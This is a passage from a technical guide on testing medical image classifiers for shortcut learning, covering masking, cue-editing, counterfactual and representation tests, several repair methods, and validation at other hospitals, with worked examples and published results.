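A masking test uses the specification's description of where the disease should be visible. The tester hides that region in every test image and calculates the AUC, then restores the region, hides everything else, and calculates the AUC again. If the model uses only the intended signal, its AUC should fall to about 0.5 when the region is hidden and stay close to its original value when only the region is visible.

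In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish collection. They looked at five conditions and trained separate networks on whole images, images without the lungs and images showing only the lungs. Cutting along the exact edge of the lungs leaves their shape visible, so the team also made versions that hid or kept a whole rectangle around them.

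Networks trained with the rectangle blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model using birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the margins of the image held more information than those three facts.

Training a new network on masked images shows only that the remaining pixels contain a cue. To test whether a model relies on that cue, testers have to train it on whole images and then give it masked ones. When Sourget and colleagues did this, the models performed better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. With only the lungs visible, some scores were near or below chance. The main weakness of this test is that the training images contain no large black shapes, so the shapes may disrupt the model's predictions regardless of what they hide.

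Some real signs of disease also lie outside the lungs. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid may extend beyond the mask. The team therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. Of 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs hidden, he identified two, one of them an enlarged heart. The sample is small, but it suggests that the networks mostly used features a doctor would not recognise as signs of disease. An explanation method called SHAP covers parts of an image and measures the effect on the model's score. It showed that the model used pacemakers as well as the heart itself to detect enlarged hearts.

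The same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye gave much more reassuring scores. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup.

| Part of the eye image shown in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its edge | 0.78 |
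| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These AUCs showed no sign of a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in images of eyes with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC of the network trained on discs alone to 1.0. They concluded that disc size affected the output, although disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that used it could do worse in groups that were rare in its training data.

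The enlargement also revealed a ring of tissue that this network had never seen in training, which may have caused some of the effect. The result doesn't show that the network trained on whole images used disc size. But it does show the main limitation of masking, which can't detect a shortcut in the same part of the image as the disease.

A model can also score well with the expected region hidden because it detects real signs of disease elsewhere in the image. Ruben Hemelings and colleagues found in 2021 that networks could detect glaucoma with the optic disc removed from the images. Glaucoma damages nerve fibres that spread across the retina, so the rest of the image may contain signs of it.

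### Adding or removing one cue

When testers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can change only that cue. Julia Winkler and colleagues did this in 2019 with a skin cancer model already on the European market. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before removing them, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanoma. The team photographed 107 harmless moles before and after drawing on the surrounding skin. The model wrongly flagged 16% of them as melanoma without ink and 54% with it. Cropping the pictures to remove the ink and the surrounding skin lowered the figure to 3%.

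Real ink avoids the artificial edges that digital editing can leave for the model to detect, but most cues are easier to add on a computer. The following hypothetical test pastes a side marker, in a style common on X-rays of ill patients, into one X-ray from each of 200 healthy patients.

| | Flagged with marker | Not flagged with marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without marker | 18 | 2 | 20 |
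| Not flagged without marker | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The false alarm rate rises from 10% to 29%, an increase of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 25). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this, using only the 42 images whose result changed. If the marker had no effect, about 21 should have changed in each direction, but 40 became false alarms and 2 stopped being false alarms. The test statistic is (40 − 2)² ÷ (40 + 2) = 34.4, well above 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed only one time in 20.

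The test needs a control, because pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb the model. The tester should paste an unrelated patch of the same size into the same 200 images and check that far fewer results change than with the marker. Comparing the raw scores also helps, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 would not count as a change at a threshold of 0.5. The tester should then remove the marker from X-rays of ill patients. If the model stops flagging these X-rays, it may miss ill patients whose images never had the marker.

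Some cues are hard to remove from a picture, so researchers exclude the images that contain them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that pneumothorax models did worse on two public datasets after the researchers excluded X-rays with chest drains. But excluding images also changes the mix of patients, so editing the drain out of the same X-ray would isolate the drain's effect better, if the result looked realistic.

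If a test finds that a cue doesn't affect the model's answer, that result applies only to that cue in the form tested. A model unaffected by one hospital's marker may still respond to another's. Scanner noise is harder to test this way because it is present throughout the image.

### Counterfactual images made by a generator

Testers can use a generative model, a network that produces images, to look for influential features without having to suggest any themselves. The generative model makes small changes to a real image until the disease model gives a different answer. Doctors then compare the original and altered images and describe what changed.

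In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues applied this method to five models that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. The generator made versions of each picture that a model scored as more or less likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. The models relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

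Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so it is an unwanted cue. It is less clear whether skin texture is unwanted, because it can reflect sun damage, which is a risk factor for melanoma. The method can show that a model responds to skin texture, but the testers have to decide whether the specification allows it.

Counterfactual images can also mislead. A generator may change several features together because they usually occur together, even if the disease model uses only one of them. It may also fail to reproduce a subtle cue, such as scanner noise, or doctors may not notice the cue when it does. Testers should therefore check each suspected feature by changing it alone, as in the marker test.

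The images also have to be generated using the model under test. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a newer generator that makes an image of a healthy retina look diseased by adding lesions while keeping the patient's blood vessels. Specialists considered the results realistic. But the gradients guiding the generator come from disease classifiers trained to be robust, so the images show what would change those classifiers' answers. An ordinary model might respond to other features.

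### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

Some cues, such as age, affect the whole image, so a tester can't paste them in or crop them out. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Alexander Brown and colleagues at Google instead trained many versions of the disease model that encoded the cue more or less strongly, then checked whether performance changed with the strength of that encoding.

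Each version has a shared section that processes the image, followed by one output for the disease and another for age. During training, the developers multiply the age output's effect on the shared section by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared section encode age more clearly, and a negative one makes it discard age information. They then freeze the shared section and train a small model on its output to measure how easily age can still be predicted.

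The invented results below show two possible outcomes. The gap is the difference in sensitivity between younger and older patients, in percentage points.

| AUC for predicting age group from the shared section | Gap in model A | Gap in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 10 |

In model A, the performance gap between the two groups grows as the model encodes age more strongly, which is evidence that the model uses age as a shortcut. Model B also has a gap, but it stays about the same however strongly the model encodes age, so the cause is more likely to be something else, such as less accurate labels for one group. Brown and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays and skin images and found cases where a shortcut did not cause the unequal performance.

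This is the most direct test of whether encoding a cue leads the model to rely on it, but it works only for recorded cues and requires the training data and enough computing power to train many models. A strongly negative factor can also remove useful information about the disease, so testers should check that overall accuracy hasn't fallen sharply in the versions they compare.

### Comparing regions and internal representations

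*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes OSCAR, a tool that turns saliency maps into a statistical test across a whole dataset. OSCAR compares three networks: the disease model under test, a model that predicts the same disease but was trained on data balanced by a characteristic such as sex, and a model that predicts the characteristic itself.

For each image, OSCAR divides the three saliency maps into the same regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all images to get one overall ranking per network. If the disease model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's ranking more closely than the balanced model's does, the disease model may be using sex as a shortcut. OSCAR can also map the regions most responsible.

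In tests on chest X-rays and brain scans, OSCAR's measures changed with how strongly sex was linked to the disease in the training data. But OSCAR has the same weaknesses as the saliency maps it uses, and its evidence is only correlational. For example, two networks may both depend on the region around the heart, one to predict the patient's sex and the other to assess the heart.

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combine many tests that work on a model's internal representations and don't need its weights. They benchmarked 13 of the tests, partly on artificial data with a planted cue of known strength. Three tests reported a shortcut every time in data that contained none. The false alarms disappeared when a shortcut counted only if at least seven of the 12 tests used on the artificial data reported it.

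On real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection, five of the 13 tests flagged age and race. Without the three unreliable tests, the count is two of ten. This is weak evidence that the networks encode age and race, but a low count doesn't show that the information is absent. Gichoya and colleagues' specially trained networks could predict race from chest X-rays very accurately. The results for age and race were identical within each network, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences. Because the tests measure whether a network encodes a cue, not whether it relies on it, the toolkit is most useful for choosing which cues to test by other methods.

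### The COVID-19 X-ray study

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* is the best example of using several methods together. DeGrave's dissertation includes a later, fuller version. The team first recreated a dataset with mismatched sources by adding 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from publications, to the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. They then built a second dataset from hospitals in one Spanish region, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

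| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model's advantage over chance fell by almost half, from 0.492 to 0.26. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop. The drop remained when the team counted images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs, which could have made the Spanish dataset harder.

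Next, they made saliency maps using expected gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. On images taken from publications, the maps highlighted added arrows.

The team then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. Training penalises the pair if an image that is converted and then converted back doesn't match the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generators altered lung haziness, as they should for COVID-19, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

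These pictures only show how the two groups of images differ, because the disease model played no part in training the generators. The team therefore gave the converted images to the disease model, and its answer reliably changed. The generators had probably altered most of the features the model used, but this test did not show which ones mattered.

To test whether the model relied on side markers, the researchers swapped them between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. For the negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19, converted from the log odds in the study, rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, so the model must have relied on other features too. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the published *p*-values, none of these swaps affected the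 positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four affected the negative image as much.

Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. That is a large relative increase, but the probability was still too low to flag the patient. The team repeated both experiments on a random sample of X-rays and confirmed that the effects were not limited to the first few images.

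Only some of the cues a model could learn from one dataset would have failed on the other. In the first dataset, 26% of images in the COVID-19 source were taken from front to back, compared with 40% in the NIH source. In the second, the figures were 58% and 5%. A model that learned this association from one dataset would be misled on the other, where it is reversed. But men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, so a model could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy on the other dataset.

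Networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray with AUCs of at least 0.949, even on the other dataset. The cues were therefore available, and the researchers judged that the disease models probably used them. The marker experiment is good evidence that a shortcut had a large effect. The team's conclusion that shortcuts accounted for most of the performance is less well supported, because no experiment measured how much of the remaining 0.26 came from the lungs.

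Retraining the model on only the central 75% of each image removed the text markers but did not improve its AUC on the other dataset. The model probably switched to other cues, as the knee X-ray networks did. An auditor who rules out or removes one cue therefore has to test the model again.

### Models that read images and text

Newer models can answer written questions about an image, and the question may reveal the answer. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues did this with image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, fell only from about 81% to 68%. Many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, so a doctor could answer some of them without the picture too. These questions are therefore a poor measure of how well a model reads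 images.

Swapping the image is a stronger test. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from about 83% to 52%, but it should have stayed about the same if the model based its answers on the images. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers.

In *MIRAGE* (2026), Mohammad Asadi and colleagues at Stanford found that leading models described findings in medical images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a model on only the text of a chest X-ray question set, and it ranked first on the benchmark. Without images, models did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied that one was present. Testers should therefore leave the prompt's wording unchanged when they remove the image, because telling the model that it is missing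 may hide the problem.

Neither test shows which part of the image a model uses. A model whose answers change with the image could still be responding to a side marker, and testers need the earlier methods to find out.

### Which method finds which cue

The table assumes that testers have the necessary access and, where a method requires it, records of the cue.

| Method | Cues it can find | Cues it is likely to miss |
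|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Small visible objects, such as markers and pacemakers | Blur, scanner noise, and anything in the same place as the disease |
| Masking | Any informative cue outside the expected region, without identifying it | Cues inside the region, such as the size of the optic disc |
| Adding or removing a cue | A suspected cue that testers can edit, such as ink or a side marker | Anything nobody suspected or can edit realistically |
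| Generated counterfactual images | Unsuspected visible features, including colour balance and skin texture | Features the generator can't draw or doctors can't see |
| Varying the encoding | Recorded characteristics that affect the whole image, such as age | Unrecorded cues |
| OSCAR | Regions linked to a recorded characteristic, such as sex | Unrecorded cues, and different cues in the same region |
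| ShortKit-ML | Recorded characteristics that the model encodes | Whether the model relies on them |
| Missing or swapped image | Clues in the text that let a model answer without the image | Shortcuts within the image |

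## Correcting a model that relies on a shortcut

A developer who finds a shortcut can alter the images, the training data, the training procedure or the model's output scores. The choice depends on what the developer knows about the shortcut and which parts of the system they can still change. A hospital that has bought a model can usually change only the images it submits and how it uses the scores.

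| Repair | What the developer must know | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from the image | Where the cue is | The images, in training and in use |
| Rebalance the data | Which training images have the cue | The training data |
| Train for the worst-served group | The same, or which images a first model gets wrong | The loss function |
| Hide the cue inside the network | Which training images have the cue | The network, or a layer added to it |
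| Learn from a clean teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut | The training procedure |
| Recalibrate each group | Whether each new patient has the cue | Only the final scores |

### Removing the cue from the image

If the cue is in a small, known area, the developer can crop or cover that area. This worked for the surgical ink in the skin cancer test but not for the COVID-19 model, probably because the rest of the X-ray contained other cues. The developer should also retrain the model on the altered images so that the covered area doesn't distort its predictions.

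Cues that affect the whole image are harder to remove. Pathology laboratories dye tissue in slightly different shades, and stain normalisation software shifts each slide's colours towards a common reference. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) tested whether a simple classifier could still identify which hospital supplied a patch, a small square cut from a slide, after normalisation. Normalisation made the hospital harder to identify for every foundation model tested, but subtler traces of it remained.

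Developers can also randomly alter images during training, for instance by changing the brightness, to make a cue less reliable. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that such alterations made race and other demographics harder to detect and improved fairness. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) warns that covering random areas of a medical image can hide a small sign of disease, and that random changes don't target any particular shortcut.

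### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to collect images that show the disease without the cue or the cue without the disease, such as untreated collapsed lungs and re-expanded lungs with the drain still in place. If that is impossible, the developer can group the existing images by cue and disease and weight them differently in the loss. Each image's weight is the number of images its group would contain if cue and disease were unrelated, divided by the number the group actually contains. The weights below are for the 1,000 invented X-rays in the data audit, of which 20% show illness and 30% come from portable machines.

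| Group | Images | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable machine | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |
| Healthy, portable machine | 160 | 240 | 1.50 |
| Ill, fixed machine | 60 | 140 | 2.33 |
| Healthy, fixed machine | 640 | 560 | 0.88 |

After weighting, 20% of patients are ill on either type of machine, so machine type alone no longer helps the model lower its loss. However, 60 images now count as 140, which also magnifies any labelling errors among them. Weighting cannot help if a group is empty, as in the COVID-19 datasets with mismatched sources, or if nobody recorded the cue.

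*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) instead added computer-generated images to under-represented groups. This is attractive for rare conditions, but a generator can leave traces in its images. If most of the images in one group are artificial, a model could learn to use those traces as a new shortcut.

### Training for the worst-served group

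Ordinary training minimises the average loss across all patients, which can fall even when the loss for a small group rises. Suppose 80 treated patients have an average loss of 0.2 and 20 untreated patients have an average loss of 1.0, giving an overall average of 0.36. A change that lowers the treated average to 0.1 and raises the untreated average to 1.2 reduces the overall average to 0.32, so it counts as an improvement under ordinary training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the highest group average. Under group DRO, the same change makes the model worse, because the highest group average rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

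Group DRO needs a group label for each training image. Just Train Twice avoids this by training a first model, then giving the images it gets wrong more weight when training a second. This assumes that a model using a shortcut will fail mostly on images where the shortcut misleads it. But the first model will also appear to fail on mislabelled images, so the second is trained with extra weight on those wrong labels. This is a serious drawback for chest X-rays with labels taken from reports.

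In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) conclude from earlier comparisons that existing corrections only partly succeed and often lower overall performance while reducing shortcut use only modestly.

### Hiding the cue inside the network

Adversarial training tries to make the cue unreadable from the network's internal representation. As in the age test by Brown and colleagues, a shared section (the encoder) feeds one classifier for the disease and another for the cue. The encoder's objective is to minimise

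*L* = *L*(disease) − λ × *L*(cue)

where each *L* on the right is the loss of one classifier and λ sets how much hiding the cue matters. The cue classifier meanwhile tries to minimise its own loss, so the two parts of the network work against each other.

Suppose the cue is which of four hospitals supplied the image, and λ is 0.5. With a disease loss of 0.30 and a hospital loss of 0.20, the objective is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. If the encoder changes so that the hospital classifier can only guess, the hospital loss rises to ln 4, or about 1.39. Even if the disease loss rises to 0.35, the objective falls to 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.34, so training moves toward the new encoder. Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the encoder's output to the cue classifier unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient sent back to the encoder.

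Feature disentanglement splits a model's representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and adds a penalty when the parts are statistically related. Methods differ mainly in how they measure that relationship. Two common measures, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only when the parts are independent.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods on two medical tasks and a set of handwritten digits. One medical task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. The other was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. The cue in that task was a faint filter added to the scans. The researchers selected training images so that cue and disease matched in 95% of cases, then tested the models on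 images where the correlation was absent and on images where it was reversed.

| Method | Lung fluid, no correlation | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, reversed | Sex readable from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
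| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

The first three numeric columns are AUCs. The last column is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained afterwards to predict sex, where 50% is chance.

Rebalancing, the simplest method, did almost as well as any other on the X-rays. Müller and Berens conclude that combining it with disentanglement gives stronger protection than rebalancing alone. The X-ray results barely support this, since the difference between 0.85 and 0.84 is well within the variation between training runs. The eye-scan results do support it, but the cue in those scans was artificial. A 95% match is also extreme, and on the handwritten digits the methods brought no substantial gain until the match exceeded 85%.

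Adversarial training may have done poorly on the X-rays because sex and disease matched in 95% of the training images. With a correlation that strong, any feature that reveals the disease also helps to predict sex, so the penalty tends to make the encoder discard it. This is a good reason to rebalance the data first, which raised the adversarial method's AUC on the reversed X-rays from 0.64 to 0.72.

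### Hospital traces in pathology foundation models

Pathology developers often use a foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, so they need corrections that don't alter the foundation model. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) found that all ten models tested strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten. The diagnostic errors could also be traced to similar-looking images from the same centre.

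Several of the same researchers then built PathoROB, a public benchmark of four datasets drawn from three sources. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) used it to test 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. PathoROB's robustness index is higher when a model's representation groups patches by biology than when it groups them by medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that scores in the 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with models trained on more data tending to score higher. None of the 20 models was fully robust, and a low index was associated with worse performance at new centres. Kömen and colleagues found that stain normalisation and batch correction, which adjusts the representations to remove differences between centres, reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

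Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small adversarial layer to frozen foundation models and tested them on distinguishing two types of breast cancer on slides from four hospitals. For UNI, a widely used model, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for cancer type fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Across all 11 models, the AUC for cancer type never fell by more than 0.02. The hospital remained easiest to identify with Phikon-v2, which had an AUC of 0.76 after the layer was added.

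These results probably overstate how well the repair would work in practice. From about 40,000 patches, Zhang kept only the 4,029 that another foundation model had already classified correctly with high confidence, so the disease task was unusually easy. The test slides came from the same four hospitals as the training slides. Zhang also does not describe training a new classifier to predict the hospital after the repair, which could reveal cues the adversary had missed. In Müller and Berens' benchmark, a classifier trained afterwards still predicted sex correctly from the adversarial model's features 69% of the time. Zhang's later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the method also maintains or improves disease classification on data from outside the training set.

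Retraining the foundation model itself can raise the PathoROB index further. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tried, with scores converging on about 0.9. The separation between tissue classes changed only slightly.

Mean-centring, a repair that takes much less work, subtracts each hospital's average representation from the representations of all its images. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested it on stomach tissue, each time holding one of five hospitals out of training. The AUC rose at four hospitals and fell at the fifth, from 0.860 to 0.850. One hospital's AUC rose from 0.784 to 0.806, but even that gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.061).

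Mean-centring can remove disease information when hospitals see different patients. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and 80% of hospital A's slides show tumour, compared with 20% of hospital B's. After subtracting each hospital's mean, a tumour at A scores 0.2 and normal tissue at B scores −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, call this general danger over-alignment. They regard a representation that no longer reveals the scanner or hospital as an intermediate result that still needs testing in a new setting.

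### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

The rebalancing and disentanglement methods above need a record of the cue for every training image, but Boland and colleagues need only a small set of carefully chosen images without the shortcut. They train a teacher network on this set, then a student network on the full, biased dataset. The student's loss has one term for disagreeing with the label and another for disagreeing with the teacher.

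The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives a 60% probability of disease and the student gives 65%, the penalty is about 0.005. If the shortcut raises the student's probability to 95%, the penalty is 0.56. Boland and colleagues apply this penalty at several depths of the network by attaching a small classifier to each chosen layer, because shortcuts affect layers well before the final output. Which layers they affect depends on whether the cue is local or spread across the image.

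They tested the method on CheXpert X-rays, skin images from ISIC 2017, and SimBA, a set of artificial brain scans with subtle differences in structure. It outperformed ordinary training and also corrections that alter images or use known groups. In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data, including when tested on data from other sources. A small teacher could also guide a larger student, which helps because a large network would overfit if trained directly on a small clean set.

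The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the clean images. A cue that nobody suspects may also be in the clean set, and the student would then learn it from both the labels and the teacher. The method reduces labelling but still depends on the audit and on clinicians who know what to exclude.

### Recalibrating each group

Kina and Petersen treat a shortcut as a calibration problem. If 75% of training patients with a chest drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without one, a well-calibrated model should give higher scores to patients with drains. Their repair adjusts each group's scores as if the disease were equally common in both. For a score *r* in a group with prevalence π, adjusted to a common prevalence π*, the new score is

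(π*/π) *r* ÷ [(π*/π) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − *r*)]

With π* at 50%, a treated patient's score of 0.6 becomes 0.33 and an untreated patient's score of 0.4 becomes 0.67, so the untreated patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve to each group, giving ill and healthy patients equal total weight.

The test used two public chest X-ray datasets in which drains and pneumothorax were strongly linked in the training images. In the table, "cue agrees" compares patients who have both pneumothorax and a drain with patients who have neither. "Cue misleads" compares patients who have untreated pneumothorax, and so no drain, with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

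| Model and dataset | Cue agrees, before → after | Cue misleads, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen), CheXpert | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

The first network ranked most of the misleading pairs in the wrong order, but changing only its scores raised the AUC to 0.73. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax and that its final classification step was the main problem. MedImageInsight, a foundation model, seems to have been overcorrected, since it now does better when the cue misleads. However, each test set had only 100 images, and a separate classifier supplied the drain labels for CheXpert.

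The large gain in AUC also wouldn't occur in an emergency alert limited to patients without drains. Recalibration shifts one group's scores relative to the other's but keeps the order of patients within each group, so the AUC among patients without drains stays the same. For a hospital using that alert, recalibration has the same effect as lowering the threshold, which would catch more collapsed lungs but also cause more false alarms. On a ward with both kinds of patient, the hospital would have to supply each patient's drain status to the software.

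### When the cue is also clinical information

Most of these repairs assume that the cue has no diagnostic value, as is the case for a side marker, but age is often informative. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and an ambiguous shadow is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. An older patient with the shadow has a 43% chance of being ill, and a younger one has a 6% chance. A model that ignores age, trained on equal numbers of older and younger patients, would estimate a 27% chance for each. At a threshold of 30%, it would miss older patients who have the disease but show no sign of it except the shadow.

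Keeping age is also risky because the model may have learned an association that exists only at the training hospital. If that hospital scans older people when they are ill and younger people for job check-ups, the tenfold difference in risk partly reflects its referral habits. As with any other cue, the developer has to ask whether the association will hold among the patients the model will be used on.

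One compromise is to reduce the image model's use of age and enter the patient's actual age separately. A hospital could then adjust the effect of age for its own patients with the formula used for the drains. The developer should fit the combined model on data containing both inputs, to avoid the kind of double counting seen with falls and hip fractures.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how models use demographic cues as shortcuts in radiology, dermatology and eye imaging. Their data included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting the shortcuts reduced the performance gaps between demographic groups on data like the training data, but the benefit often did not hold at new sites. This is probably because a correction is fitted to one hospital's mix of patients and diseases, which other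 hospitals don't share. The fairest models at new sites tended to be those that encoded less demographic information. The study measured fairness between groups, so it doesn't show whether corrections for drains or markers also weaken at new sites.

### Retesting the repaired model

A repair produces a new model, and results from the old one no longer apply. The developer should repeat these tests, using images that played no part in choosing the repair:

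1. Repeat the test that exposed the shortcut, such as pasting in the marker, and add a test set in which the correlation is reversed.
2. Retest on matched patients.
3. Repeat the masking and counterfactual tests, in case the network has switched to another cue.
4. Measure sensitivity and specificity again in each subgroup named in the specification.
5. Check calibration and choose the threshold again, since rebalancing changes the disease rate that the model's scores reflect.

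Developers often skip the last of these. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images.

Most repairs have a setting such as λ, and developers try many values, so the chosen repair needs to be tested on fresh images. If a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 64%.

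Some results are reason enough to abandon the model. If its AUC on matched patients is still close to 0.5, as it was for the hip fracture model, its scores contain little information about the disease. Abandoning the model is also justified if it can't beat a simple model built from facts the hospital already records, or if its sensitivity in the patients who matter most stays below the pass mark. The developers should agree on these limits, and on how many repairs to attempt, before they start.

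## Testing the model at other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data. A new hospital has its own scanners, staff and referral habits, so a cue that predicted the disease at the training hospital may not predict it at the new one. But a badly designed test can miss a shortcut, and performance can drop for reasons other than a shortcut.

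### Designing the test

Before testing the model at another hospital, the developer should freeze its weights, image-processing software and threshold. Choosing a new threshold after seeing that hospital's results would make the model seem more accurate than it would have been on its first day there. If the threshold is wrong, the developer should report that result, then change the threshold and test the new version on other patients.

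The data audit's list of suspected cues can help the developer choose test hospitals. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* argues that a test is truly external only if something relevant differs, such as the scanner manufacturer, the imaging protocol or the patients. Two hospitals that share scanners, side markers and radiologists hardly differ. If the developer suspects that a model relies on signs that an image came from a portable X-ray machine, the best test site is one that uses these machines for both ill and healthy patients.

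At each site, the test should include consecutive patients, that is, everyone who had the scan for the specified reason during a set period. The developer should keep to the reference standard and subgroups in the specification, because searching other subgroups afterwards could produce a good or bad score by chance.

The number of ill patients determines how precisely the test can measure sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the measured sensitivity, *p*, where *n* is the number of ill patients. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, the test needs about 139 ill patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means scanning about 2,800 people.

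For each hospital, the report should give the AUC, the calibration, and the sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold. When Rafferty and Rajan tested chest X-ray models on datasets from other institutions, measures that depend on the threshold or on prevalence fell much more sharply than the AUC. Most models kept a high sensitivity but lost specificity. One model instead flagged almost nobody, with a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%.

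Published guidance often leaves out part of this design. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI. Only 11.4% met its standard for rigorous validation, which requires an independent dataset and attention to study design.

### How often performance falls

The most widely cited figures come from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a systematic review of 86 algorithms.

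| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 of 86 (81%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 of 86 (24%) |

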